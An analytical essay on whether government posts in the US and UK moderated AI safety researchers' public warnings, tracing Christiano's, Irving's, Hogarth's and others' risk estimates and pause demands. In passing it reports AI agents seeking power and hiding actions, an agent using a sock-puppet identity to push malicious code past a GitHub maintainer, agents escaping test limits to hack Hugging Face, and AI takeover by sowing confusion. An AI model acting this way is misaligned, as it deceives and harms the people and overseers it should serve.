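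His policy demands were also fairly mild. Later in 2023 he led a push for AI companies to adopt responsible scaling policies, in which a developer says in advance which dangerous abilities would require stronger safeguards, and promises to pause building bigger models if it doesn't have those safeguards. He discussed the idea for nearly half an hour in an interview that year with Patel, a podcaster. In the same interview he gave a 15% chance of very powerful AI by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040, which Patel called relatively modest timelines. Someone with those timelines has less reason to want an immediate halt to AI development.

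Christiano does not appear to have been calling for an immediate halt to AI development before he joined the government, so he had no such demand to drop. If the post moderated him, it made him say less often, less strongly or less precisely how dangerous he thought AI was.

### In government from April 2024

The official record contains little about Christiano's views in office. The only duties listed in his NIST staff biography are testing and contributing guidance on how to run tests and reduce the risks of advanced models. The biography does not mention AI takeover.

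Christiano did not hide his earlier opinions, though. By May 2024 he had added his new job title, head of AI safety, to his personal website, which still linked to his blog and his writing about alignment. Readers could easily find his 22% estimate for AI takeover there. But he does not seem to have published another estimate until September 2026, more than three years after the first set, and in the meantime readers had no way of knowing whether he still believed the old one.

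The evidence that Christiano went quiet more generally comes mostly from other people's memories. The LessWrong commenter who thought he had traded away his voice had the impression that he went quiet both on the forum and in the Slack workspace of the Constellation research centre. The commenter who wondered whose posts to read instead also dated the change to Christiano's government job. Both are regular readers with no obvious reason to invent this, but neither counted his posts, and the first admitted to not having been at Constellation for a long time.

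Longterm Wiki, a reference site, summarized Christiano's Alignment Forum profile in March 2026. The summary lists ideas he was already known for before he took office, such as responsible scaling policies and the risk of "irreversible human disempowerment". This is weak evidence that he posted less after taking office, because the profile shows his top posts first and the summary might have looked much the same if he had kept posting every week.

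Christiano continued to do mathematical work in public while apparently not telling the public how likely he thought an AI takeover was. By May 2026, the Alignment Research Center's blog listed a post on joint technical research with him as one of the collaborators. He also lectured in 2026 at a mathematics institute at the University of California, Los Angeles, on estimating neural networks' behavior from their inner workings. Lack of time could explain some of his silence about takeover risk, since colleagues can write up joint research for him but not his opinions. It seems unlikely to explain all of it, because he could give a new estimate in one sentence.

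American ethics rules allowed him to make that statement in a personal capacity, but he had other reasons to hold back. A new prediction of doom in his first months would have helped the NIST staff who had reportedly objected to his appointment. His job was also to test the models of companies whose employees read the forums he used to write on, and an offhand comment about a new model might have sounded like an official finding. By the commenters' account, his silence began under President Biden, so the Trump administration can't have started it, but that administration's hostility to talk of AI doom in its first year could well have prolonged it.

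If he also withdrew from the Slack workspace, rules about public speech are a poor explanation, because the workspace was not public. A wish to avoid conflicts of interest or leaks of confidential test results would fit better. However, the withdrawal is the part of the commenters' story with the weakest evidence.

One critic described Christiano's earlier writing as respectable and "never rhetorically alarming", and saw him as an optimistic counterweight to people who were warning about AI. Others replied that he had played that part only within the AI safety community, where his main opposite was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a much more pessimistic writer. On either account, he had explained carefully, with numbers, why he was somewhat less worried than the pessimists and far more worried than most people, and the public lost those explanations in 2024. Some of what he left unsaid in those years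 might have been reassuring.

### The September 2026 statement

In August 2026 Christiano announced in *Returning to ARC* that he was going back to run the Alignment Research Center. He expected to focus mainly on its research for the next six months, and said he would still spend some time advising governments and AI developers. He wrote about his plans in an upbeat tone, calling the research an "ambitious bet".

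Christiano's statement on joining the OpenAI board, published on 9 September, was much more pessimistic. He wrote that he now believed there was a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". In a footnote he put this risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and added that the numbers were his subjective beliefs and did not come from a precise model.

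The argument has two parts, and the first is about speed. AI systems may soon be able to do all the work of AI research. If they can, each improvement will produce more and better AI systems to do that work, so the next improvement will come faster. Christiano was very unsure when this would begin, and thought it could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. He thought that once it began, six months might bring more progress in algorithms than the field had made since 2017, when researchers invented the Transformer, the design behind today's chatbots.

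The second part is that developers train AI agents by rewarding them for success, and an agent that pursues reward may learn to seek power, resist control and hide what it has done. Christiano wrote that recent incidents suggested this was no longer only theoretical. If companies built superintelligence without better alignment methods, he expected humanity to lose control of it permanently, and "then most people could die".

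He asked for less than you might expect from this argument. He thought the world would need domestic and international coordination to make the risk acceptable. His list of things companies could do on their own includes "slowing development as necessary" in brackets, which leaves the companies to decide when slowing is necessary. This is vaguer than the responsible scaling policies of 2023 and not obviously a stronger demand.

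Readers inferred from notes on public communication that Christiano added for LessWrong that his position as a director may have softened the statement's tone. The critic who called him never rhetorically alarming found the softer tone funny because the statement came a few weeks after front-page stories about AI systems committing crimes. Another commenter disagreed and thought the statement was stark compared with his earlier writing. This commenter thought the directorship had probably made it milder, but that the growing danger had more than offset this.

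Comparing what Paul Christiano said before taking a government post with what he said while in it shows only the combined effect of the post and whatever else changed his public statements over that time. The post could have softened his statements even if they became harsher overall. To measure that softening, we would need to know what he would have said without the post.

### The November lectures and interview

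Christiano was blunter two months later, when he gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series hosted by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, in Toronto from 9 to 11 November. Wells quotes him defining a takeover as a situation in which AI systems "call the shots" and neither an ordinary person nor Donald Trump could stop them, just as an ordinary person could not stop the US military. If development continued as fast as possible, he thought a takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip". He hoped the real risk was lower because governments might sharply slow development, but said it would be exceptionally high even then. He told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them.

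He also gave examples, which the September statement had not. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) recounts one that he took from a UK AISI evaluation of Anthropic's Claude. An agent had posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a task, and when a human maintainer got in the way, it created a second identity to argue that the code was reasonable. On the second night he described how an AI system resisting a government could play people with conflicting goals against each other. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he thought "a person on the street" might be unable to tell whether AI, the government or the technology companies had caused the trouble.

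Christiano made his clearest policy demand up to that point in an interview with Patel published on 16 November. He argued that AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft. If a company made a breakthrough and then saw its models behaving dangerously, it might decide to slow down. But if China or someone else had already stolen the method, they could move ahead quickly, and the company would find it very hard to stay slow. Each improvement made under weak security would therefore make it harder to stop later.

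Constantin reported Christiano as saying that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of their work on algorithms. Christiano thought fixing the security would take months, possibly six to twelve. He admitted that few people shared his view, but thought a pause was reasonably likely if everyone at the two companies agreed on it.

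This is a call for a limited pause. It covers work on algorithms and would end when security improved, and he addressed it to companies rather than ministers. It is still more than he asked for in 2023 or in September. He argued for it partly on grounds of American national security, which might appeal to Washington. He may have picked up this way of arguing at the institute, although anyone trying to persuade Americans to slow down has to address China.

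### Whether he had left CAISI

It is less clear than it should be whether Christiano still held a government post when he made these statements, which makes them harder to interpret.

In June 2026 his profile on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, listed him as a "technical advisor" at CAISI and said that he had previously run the Alignment Research Center. He was apparently no longer head of AI safety by then, although some articles still used that title. By August the profile listed him as executive director of the Alignment Research Center and a technical adviser at CAISI, so his main job was no longer in government.

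In September, the OpenAI Foundation described Christiano's advisory role as current, while Axios used the past tense. OpenAI had more reason to be accurate, since it was explaining how it would handle a conflict of interest. But little of his original job can have remained, because the government had hired him to work on evaluations, and he was recused from all model evaluations and everything related to OpenAI.

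The November biographies describe his government work as over. The AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* calls him "previously the technical director" of the US institute, and Patel introduced him as its former head of AI safety. But both describe the senior job, and a part-time advisory role could have continued without being mentioned. No departure date seems to be public.

Christiano most likely began as a full-time official, had become an adviser by June 2026, had moved his main job elsewhere by August, and was still advising when he wrote the September statement. If so, he warned of irreversible loss of control while holding a government post, which is evidence against the idea that any official role silences a researcher. It is consistent with the idea that the kind of role matters, because he gave the warning after government had stopped being his main employer and he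 had withdrawn from the sensitive work.

### Comparing the numbers

The table sets out his main estimates with the event and period that each one covers.

| Date | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI takeover, with realistic efforts to prevent it | Any date | 22% |
| 2023 | AI takeover, with no policy effort | Any date | About 50% |
| September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control after rapid AI progress | One year | 4% |
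| September 2026 | The same | Three years | 15% |
| November 2026 | AI takeover, if development continues at full speed | Three years | "Something like a coin flip" |
| November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |

To compare the 22% with September's 15%, we can convert both to a yearly risk, *r*. Christiano gave no end date for the 22%, so we assume a constant yearly risk over 20 years. The chance of getting through all 20 years without a takeover is then (1 − *r*)^20. Setting this equal to 78% gives a yearly risk of about 1.2%. The September estimate covers three years, so (1 − *r*)^3 must equal 85%, which gives a yearly risk of about 5.3%, more than four times the earlier one.

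The 20 years are only an assumption, but for the 2023 estimate to match 5.3% a year, the whole 22% would have to fall within about four and a half years, before the end of 2027. Christiano plainly did not believe that, since he gave only a 15% chance of very powerful AI by 2030. Multiplying that 15% by the 22% suggests that in 2023 he would have put the risk of takeover by 2030 at roughly 3%. This estimate is crude because it treats a takeover as equally likely whenever powerful AI arrives, but no reasonable adjustment would raise it to the 15% he was giving by September 2026 for the three years to September 2029.

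The event in his September footnote was also, if anything, narrower, since it was loss of control through a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities, whereas the 22% covered takeover by any route. The comparison therefore probably understates how much his worry had grown. Readers could miss the change because 15% was also his 2023 figure for a takeover, at any date, by systems that humans build.

His estimates that assume little restraint moved in the same direction. In 2023 he put the chance of takeover at about 50% if nobody made any policy effort to prevent it. In November 2026 he gave about the same odds for the next three years alone if development continued at full speed. The two conditions aren't identical, but they are close enough to show that he had mainly changed his view of how much time was left.

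The rise between September and November is harder to measure, because "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" only distinguishes between orders of magnitude. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between 1% and 10% is a little over 3%, so he could truthfully have said this while still believing the risk was 4%, as he had in September. His other remarks suggest that he had become more worried. He called the short-term risk "pretty severe" and said he had been moved by hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in about a month, and by a finding from METR, an independent evaluator, that AI progress at Anthropic had sped up sharply. A reasonable guess is that his one-year estimate had roughly doubled.

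He held the same seat on OpenAI's board throughout those two months, so taking the seat can't explain why he became blunter. New evidence about AI is a better explanation, and it is the one he gave. If he had left a full-time government job in mid-October, many people would have credited the change to his new freedom, and they would have been largely wrong. But he may have given up his advisory role at CAISI during the same weeks, and a new director's first written statement is likely to be more diplomatic than what he says an hour into a podcast.

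The same caution applies to the longer gap between 2023 and 2026, because only Christiano and the people he was advising know when he became more alarmed. He told his Toronto audience that the previous three to six months had been extremely alarming to people who followed the field closely, which suggests that much of his alarm dated from the middle of 2026. If so, his silence delayed the public's learning of it by only a few months. If he had already reached an estimate of 10% over three years by the start of 2025, his silence kept a much more serious warning out of public debate for well over a year.

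## British appointees: Hogarth, Krueger, Irving and Dalrymple

American rules left Christiano fairly free to voice his own opinions, so they explain little of his silence in government. British rules are stricter, and the four best-known British appointees held different kinds of post. If rules keep appointees quiet, Irving, a full-time civil servant, should have been the most guarded in office, and Dalrymple, at the arm's-length agency ARIA, the most outspoken. That is roughly what happened, though Hogarth fits less well, since as an outside chair he had more freedom than Irving but seems to have said less about the dangers of AI.

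### Ian Hogarth, from essayist to chair

In April 2023 Hogarth published an essay in the *Financial Times* that called for slowing the race towards "God-like AI". Al-Sibai quoted it at length in *Machine Learning Investor Warns AI Is Becoming Like a God*. Hogarth used "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent computer that learns on its own, needs no supervision and can transform the world around it. He wrote that it might bring about "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". He was less definite about the timing, noting that estimates ranged from a decade to half a century or more.

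Hogarth described a conversation with a machine learning researcher who thought that AI as capable as a person could arrive at any time "from now onwards". He asked the researcher, "shouldn't you warn people about what's happening?" The researcher clearly felt the responsibility, but seemed to Hogarth to be "pulled along by the rapidity of progress". Hogarth thought about the world his four-year-old son would grow up in, and became angry that a few private companies could make decisions affecting every life on Earth without democratic oversight. He admitted that he was part of the AI industry himself, having invested in more than 50 AI startups.

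Besides a slowdown, Hogarth's essay called for more spending on alignment research, cooperation between companies and openness to some government oversight, according to Longreads' short summary, *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023). Hogarth had little hope of getting all this soon. He expected the race to continue and thought it would probably take "a major misuse event" to wake up the public and governments.

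Two months later the government made him chair of its taskforce, and from then on he spoke mostly about building an institution. In his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) announced that Irving and the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield were joining. He also said that the institute had 23 technical researchers and wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year. In a later post for the AI Security Institute, he recalled that the technology department had employed one AI researcher when he arrived. When the institute dropped "Safety" from its name in February 2025, SC Magazine UK's *AI Safety Institute Takes New Name to Include Security* quoted him, as chair, on its focus.

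In May 2026 Hogarth told a reporter for The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that he believed in "the importance of getting the technology right" and that government had a role to play. This is much milder than "destruction of the human race". But the comparison isn't fair, because Hogarth wrote his essay himself, while a journalist picked this remark for an article about the institute. He may have said stronger things in the same conversation.

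Hogarth does not seem to have repeated the call to slow down since becoming chair. The code of conduct for board members only partly explains this. It discourages political statements about the body's work, but he had addressed his essay mainly to companies and other people in the industry, so he could have repeated the call without criticising a minister. Doing so would still have been awkward, because newspapers would have reported that the British government's AI chief wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down, and the institute needs those companies' goodwill.

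He may also have felt that he was acting on another part of the essay. He had complained that nobody was overseeing the companies, and he then helped create a public body that tests their models before release. This falls well short of the democratic oversight he wanted, though. The New York Times noted that the institute has no regulatory power and that its researchers do not learn how companies train their best models.

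Money is an unlikely reason for his restraint, because the job probably cost him a fortune. He had been an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the parties calculated the price as of June 2023, when he became chair, so that he would not benefit from later developments. The New York Times put Anthropic's value at about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and said it could soon be worth $900 billion. Later share issues would have diluted his stake, but not by nearly enough to offset that increase. "I've got a mortgage, so it wasn't a trivial decision at all", he told the newspaper. He also sold his shares in Conjecture, whose leaders complained in 2023 about people who softened their demands to be taken seriously.

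Such a sacrifice counts against the idea that he was bought. But it could make the effectiveness trap worse, since someone who has given up that much for a job has a strong reason to believe it is worth protecting.

The question Hogarth put to the researcher in 2023 now applies to him. If he still thinks that AI companies may destroy humanity, shouldn't he warn people? He could reply that he already did, in a national newspaper essay that anyone can still read. But an essay from 2023 doesn't show whether he has become more or less worried since then.

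Hogarth probably still chairs the AI Security Institute, so we can't yet compare his public positions in office with those he takes after leaving. His last listed term ended in December 2025, but the institute still called him chair the following summer. It has since announced a new director and a vice-chair, and neither announcement mentioned a new chair.

### David Krueger after the founding team

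Krueger initiated the 2023 Statement on AI Risk. It included no specific policy proposals, so it shows little about which policies he wanted at the time. Anyone who compares it with his present views will probably overestimate how much they have changed.

Mattila reported in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that Krueger spent six months helping to establish the British institute and left in early 2024. There seems to be little record of what he said publicly during those months, so his case is mostly a comparison of his public positions before and after the post.

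Since leaving, he has become one of the most radical public critics of AI development. In 2025 he founded Evitable, which aims to "put an end to the reckless race to develop superintelligence". He wants international limits on what AI systems can do, and expects governments, above all those of the United States and China, to enforce them. He has also suggested that the most robust way to stop the race would be to stop producing advanced AI chips.

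That last proposal goes well beyond a pause in training. Developers who agreed to a pause would keep their data centres and could start training again, openly or in secret, as soon as the agreement broke down. If nobody made new chips, a developer who wanted to cheat would have only the old ones. Presumably this is why Krueger calls the idea robust, though it would also hurt many people who use such chips for harmless purposes.

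He now thinks that human extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments around the world change course. The condition is easy to lose in a headline. Suppose, for illustration, that he saw a 60% chance of extinction if governments carried on as they are, a 10% chance if they changed course, and even odds that they would change. His overall estimate would then be 35%, which is below 50%.

According to Mattila, Krueger has also described many of the methods used in work on AI risk as "silly" and "BS" since leaving the institute, because he thinks they are inadequate to the scale of the challenge. These remarks are not evidence that he resigned in protest, since he made them after he left, and Mattila's introduction gives the date of his departure but no reason for it.

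Krueger's reason for leaving would matter for the selection view. If he left because he found the institute too timid, it lost one of its most radical members without anyone asking him to soften what he said, and the people who remained would have sounded milder on average. If he left for some ordinary reason, his case has nothing to do with selection. Either way, half a year of government work did not make him milder afterwards.

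### Geoffrey Irving in March and June 2026

Irving's case allows a closer comparison than Hogarth's or Krueger's because he gave two long interviews on much the same subjects within four months, the first while he was a civil servant and the second soon after he left.

Irving's main worry seems to predate his government job. In the second interview he recalled an argument with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, when they both worked at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought that if you trained a model on a lot of good behaviour and then scaled it up, the good behaviour would carry over. Irving expected a "phase shift" when models became more capable than people. Everything researchers knew would come from before the shift, so they could not be sure the models would still behave well after it.

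His own experiments had made him distrustful. Around 2022 he worked at DeepMind on Sparrow, a chatbot that the team had trained mainly to answer factual questions without saying anything racist, which it did fairly well. When the team then trained it to write poetry too, it produced "incredibly horrible poetry about racism" while still answering factual questions politely. He recalled this in 2026, and he may remember himself as more worried than he was at the time. But his account fits his research from those years, much of which was about how people could check the work of AI systems more capable than themselves.

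Irving gave fairly mild reasons for joining the government. In *Why I joined AISI*, he argued that coordination was important and under-resourced. Around the same time he wrote that risky actions are easier to avoid if there are plenty of "safe, beneficial actions to choose instead", a passage he quoted again in *Reflections on AISI*. Neither remark is a demand to slow down. But he had already taken the job by then, so they are not really evidence of how he would have spoken without it.

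He kept writing for other researchers while in office. His LessWrong page lists five posts between May and August 2025, on technical methods for supervising AI and on a research programme the institute had started. Someone who only counted posts would conclude that the job had not silenced him.

On 1 March 2026 Irving talked for about two hours with Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in the episode *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*. He said early on that what he could say was mostly also the institute's official view, which was that people should be very uncertain about how AI will develop. He placed significant probability on fast progress but would not say how fast, because he did not talk about exact timelines.

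Irving was much franker about the AI companies' plans for preventing loss of control. He said the companies hope to monitor their models closely for long enough to have AI do the safety research and find better methods. He thought this might work, but said that nobody would know with confidence that it would work until it had, and that the safety measures could all fail for the same reason.

Irving and Labenz discussed this in terms of "nines", an engineering measure of reliability in which one nine means a system works 90% of the time and two nines means 99%. Irving doubted that the companies' plan would reach even a couple of nines. Labenz asked whether Irving's own probability of doom was therefore at least 10%, since a plan with only one nine would fail 10% of the time. Irving declined to answer, saying he preferred to "not give numbers to things as a civil servant".

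If the plan has fewer than two nines, its chance of failure is more than 1%. This is not a lower limit on Irving's probability of doom, because people might notice the failure in time and do something else. Irving withheld that probability but still conveyed most of the warning, since nobody could have found his remark reassuring and he added that the institute regarded loss of control as a potential catastrophic risk.

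Irving's refusal is unusually good evidence about motive because he cited his status as an official when he declined. Outsiders have to guess why Christiano and Hogarth said less.

His farewell post of May 2026 was more measured than the interview. On loss of control, he wrote that there was "wide disagreement about the plausibility of the threat and its details". He said the world faced a mixture of risks, some already here and others only "maybe", and hoped people would find the wisdom to work on both. All this is true, but he did not say which side of the disagreement he was on. He had told Labenz that people in government and elsewhere pushed back against the idea of loss of control, and that the institute wanted to give them as much evidence as it could. Those who disagreed presumably included some of the people he had spent two years trying to persuade.

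On 29 June he recorded an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, and it came out in August. He had left the institute by then and co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit that studies how to align superintelligence. The interviewer, Tom Reed, who had also worked at UK AISI, asked when it would be right to slow down. Irving said "Now", and added that a careful analysis would put the right time some way in the past, "because we're just too close to this crazy future".

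He also gave the kind of timeline that he had withheld in March. He expected superintelligence in roughly two to three years, though he allowed that it could take 10 or 20 and hoped that it would. He wanted governments to act at three levels:

- build defences against biological and cyber attacks, which any country can do alone
- arrange pauses of at least a few months when a company is close to training a very dangerous model, so that people can move from capabilities work to safety
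- try to negotiate a longer slowdown or pause between countries

Irving thought it would be hard for any one company or country to slow down alone, but that agreement among fewer than ten people, mainly company chiefs and the leaders of a few countries, would be enough. He admitted that a halt would mean giving up stronger, more useful models. He thought this was bearable because people had barely begun to learn how to use existing models and could keep finding new uses for them for years.

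His opinion of the companies' safety plans had hardly changed since March. In June he still thought the plans could work, still knew of no strong argument that they would, and called the whole thing "very dicey". But he added a timeline and a demand for a slowdown. He had refused to give a timeline as an official, and British rules would have barred him from demanding a slowdown while ministers opposed a pause.

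Irving could have changed his mind about a slowdown in the spring, when companies released several much stronger models. His answer is some evidence against this, since he thought the right moment had already passed, but he could have formed that view after the releases. At least one alarming event could not have influenced him, because it happened after he recorded his interview. House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the committee chair Chi Onwurah to the AI minister, describes how several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

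His new job may also have mattered, because a slowdown would give Resolution the time it needs for its research. Reed, a former colleague, also asked him the question directly, which makes a direct answer more likely. Still, the rules are the simplest explanation for the difference between the two interviews, and he had brought up his official status himself.

This case is evidence against the co-optation view. Any caution Irving learned during his two years in government lasted only weeks after he left. He also spoke out without having turned against the institution. In the same interview, he said that many safety researchers at AI companies should leave and join governments.

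However, he had planned to stay on as an adviser to UK AISI. In the June interview he said "we" when talking about the institute, then corrected himself and said he meant before he left. If he had already become an adviser, he was calling for a slowdown while he held a part-time government post. The rules for outside advisers would usually allow that.

### David Dalrymple's warning from inside ARIA

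In January 2026 Dalrymple, then a programme director at ARIA, told the *Guardian* that the world "may not have time" to prepare for the safety risks of advanced AI. GMX's *Tech expert fears the world won't 'have time' to prepare* quotes him as saying that people should worry about systems that can do everything humans do to get things done in the world, "but better". He expected such systems to outcompete us. He is the clearest British example of somebody in a government post giving a strong public warning.

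He could say this partly because ARIA's staff are not civil servants. Parliament created the agency in a 2022 act, and Onwurah's letter described it as "a public body that invests taxpayer money into cutting-edge research". She asked the minister how the government had ensured confidence in ARIA's independence, but she was worried about its chair taking a job at Anthropic, not about ministers restricting what its staff say.

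Newspapers did not always distinguish Dalrymple's views from his employer's. DigiconAsia's *UK AI expert warns of accelerating safety risks* (2026) reported that ARIA itself had warned that humanity was running out of time, although Dalrymple had been giving his own opinion. Civil service rules exist partly to prevent this sort of confusion, which arose within days in his case.

The reports also garbled Dalrymple's dates. DigiconAsia reported that civilisation might lose control by late 2026, while The Tribune's headline was *What the UK-based researcher is warning about AI in about 5 years*. Someone tracking whether he had become more or less worried could reach either conclusion, depending on which report they read.

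ARIA had published a calmer version of Dalrymple's thinking less than six weeks before. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview dated 28 November, he said that every leading model of the past 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He based this on a run of four or five models, and noted that measurements by METR, the independent evaluator, had also exceeded expectations.

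He had also acted on it. His programme develops mathematical tools for proving that a system will behave as intended, and he had planned a competition to choose and pay a dedicated team to build specialised AI that could use them. By the autumn he expected that ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. He told two colleagues that he would probably reject every applicant. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed, and they cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed.

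The programme now focuses on the tools themselves. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a firewall with a mathematical proof of its security. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to communicate over dedicated wires but now often use the internet, which makes them more exposed to attackers using AI. He chose this kind of project partly because he had come to think AI would change society sooner than he had expected, and software projects show results quickly.

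Dalrymple therefore did not have to stay quiet in public to have influence. He redirected a public research programme in November and gave an alarming interview in January. But his influence is unusually secure, because a programme director decides which research to fund and can do so even if ministers dislike his press coverage. Irving needed officials to keep asking for his advice, and his institute needed companies to keep sending it their models. This difference may explain Dalrymple's freedom to speak as much as his not being a civil servant does.

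He also does not seem to have asked for a pause. He warned that time was short and that AI was advancing faster than efforts to make it safe, but he left ministers to draw their own conclusions. His case shows that a British public employee can warn forcefully about AI risk and that his agency can publish some of the reasoning behind the warning. It does not show whether he could have told the government to seek a halt.

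Still, Irving was more guarded than Dalrymple. About eight weeks after Dalrymple's warning appeared, Irving told Labenz that, as a civil servant, he could not give numbers. Both men were worried, worked for British public bodies and were looking at the same models. Their private estimates may have differed, but only Irving's contract required him to be careful.

### Jade Leung and Nitarshan Rajkumar

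The public record for the other two British appointees is too thin to show a change. In May 2026 Leung told The New York Times that what kept her up at night was "the relative speed of the technology" compared with governments and other institutions that have to respond to it. This is a real concern, but general enough that a minister could comfortably have said the same. There is no comparable statement from her years at OpenAI.

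The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) reports that in September she decided to give up her full-time jobs as the prime minister's adviser and the institute's chief technology officer because of personal circumstances. She became the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The announcement quotes Burnham and the AI minister praising her work but contains no statement from Leung. Her new posts are more like Hogarth's than Irving's, so if she now speaks more bluntly about the risks, that would suggest that full-time office had restrained her public statements.

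Rajkumar was the only AI researcher Hogarth found in the technology department in June 2023. He left in August 2024 and has been out of full-time government work for longer than Irving, but no public statements from before, during or after his time in the civil service show him becoming milder or more alarmed about catastrophe.

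## Comparing the cases: how much the posts explain

The gaps in Leung's and Rajkumar's records are typical. Christiano is the only one of the eight appointees whose public positions we can follow before, during and after full-time government work, and even for him there is little on record from his years in office. In the table, "none known" means the person spoke in public during that period but does not seem to have said anything of that kind, and "unknown" means there is too little on record to tell.

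| Person and post | Period | Volume of warnings | Wording | Estimate | Slowdown or pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, full-time US official, later adviser | Before | High | Measured and detailed | 22% for AI takeover | Saw benefits in a global pause but did not campaign for one |
| | Full-time official | Low, as readers remember it | Unknown | None known | None known |
| | Adviser or former official | High | "Irreversible loss of control", later blunter | 15% over three years, later higher | Companies should pause work on algorithms |
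| Irving, full-time UK official | Before | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| | In office | Technical posts and at least one long interview | Frank about companies' safety plans | Declined to give one | None known |
| | After | At least one long interview | "Very dicey" | Superintelligence in two to three years, no risk figure known | Slow down now |
| Hogarth, outside chair of UK AISI | Before | One prominent essay | "Destruction of the human race" | None known | Slow the race |
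| | In office | Low | Mild | None known | None known |
| | After | Probably still in post | – | – | – |
| Krueger, six months with the UK taskforce | Before | Unknown | Extinction as a global priority | Unknown | Unknown |
| | In office | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| | After | High | "Reckless race" | Extinction "more likely than not" unless governments change course | International limits, perhaps no new advanced chips |
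| Dalrymple, programme director at ARIA | Before | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| | In office | At least one newspaper interview | The world "may not have time" | None known | None known |
| | After | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Leung, full-time UK official, now part-time | Before | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| | Full-time official | Low | General | None known | None known |
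| | Part-time | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Rajkumar, full-time UK official | All periods | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Burns, director of CAISI for a few days | All periods | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

From the table, we can compare time in office with the years before it only for Christiano and Hogarth, and with the period afterwards only for Christiano and Irving.

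### How far public warnings fell in office

Public warnings declined in both cases where we can make the comparison. Christiano mainly gave fewer warnings, while Hogarth mainly softened his wording and also dropped his call to slow down.

Full-time officials dropped numerical estimates more consistently than any other part of their warnings. Neither Christiano nor Irving seems to have published a new probability of catastrophe while government was his main employer. This isn't surprising, because a number is easier to put in a headline than the rest of a warning and harder to defend to a sceptical colleague.

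It is less clear how much the public lost. In the spring of 2023, people could already find several estimates from Christiano besides those in his April post. *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), a blog post that collected experts' estimates in March, listed his as 10% to 20%. About a week after the April post, Fortune (2023) quoted him as giving a 10% to 20% chance of a takeover that leaves most humans dead, and even odds of "doom". These figures describe different outcomes, but a casual reader could have taken his estimate to be anything from 10% to 50%.

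Another estimate in 2024 would have added little to that. The bigger loss was that nobody outside his circle could see when his estimate was rising.

### Rules and choices

Rules most clearly explain Irving's refusal to give numbers. They explain only part of Hogarth's restraint and little of Christiano's.

The two best-documented cases suggest that rules are not the main cause of silence. Full-time officials faced stricter rules in Britain than in the United States, yet Irving, a British official, spoke at length on The Cognitive Revolution about weak safety techniques, while Christiano, a US official, seems to have said almost nothing about AI takeover.

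The institutes' remits probably explain much of this difference. Irving could discuss loss of control as part of his job, with his employer's approval, whereas Christiano would have had to speak for himself. Strict rules with a clear procedure may also be easier to live with than loose rules without one. A British scientist with permission for an interview knows she is protected, whereas an American has to guess how superiors will react to each remark. But with only one person from each institute, the difference could easily be due to temperament.

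Christiano and Hogarth therefore held back more than the rules required. They may have deliberately given up speaking publicly in exchange for influence, or they may have fallen into the effectiveness trap.

### Speaking out after leaving

Irving, Krueger and Christiano all gave strong warnings after government stopped being their main employer. This counts against the idea that a government post permanently moderates what people say in public.

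Rajkumar is an easily forgotten exception. When he left in August 2024, he posted a list of things he had spent two years creating, including the institute and the AI Safety Summit, and called the work "an honour and a privilege", as UKTN reported. He may have had no earlier warnings to return to. But leavers who speak out attract more attention than those who stay quiet, so anyone who collects examples from the news will overestimate how often people speak out.

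Three outspoken leavers are also a small sample. If leavers were just as likely to become milder as blunter, there would be a one in eight chance that all three became blunter. The chance was higher in 2026 because many people who follow AI were becoming more worried.

People also speak out when they leave companies. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported one such departure on the day Christiano published his statement about joining OpenAI's board. Some of the candour people show after leaving a government job may come simply from having left an employer.

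### Calls for a pause

If the main conflict is with ministers' policy, researchers in office should avoid calling for a pause more consistently than they avoid warning of risk. The eight cases fit this, though they are limited evidence. None of the eight researchers seems to have called for a pause or a slowdown while serving as a full-time official, a chair or a programme director, though Irving and Dalrymple both gave serious warnings. Irving, Krueger and Christiano all now want some kind of slowdown.

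But Hogarth is the only appointee who had clearly made a demand that could later disappear. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, published in October 2023, Christiano thought that even very good company policies would leave some of the risk, and that a durable, global and properly enforced pause that also covered hardware would reduce it further. He also thought such a pause would be hard to achieve and would have major drawbacks. Campaigners for a halt were unimpressed, and had already singled him out for his silence on whether AI development should stop. He joined the government about six months later. If he had joined six months earlier, they might well have attributed that silence to the job.

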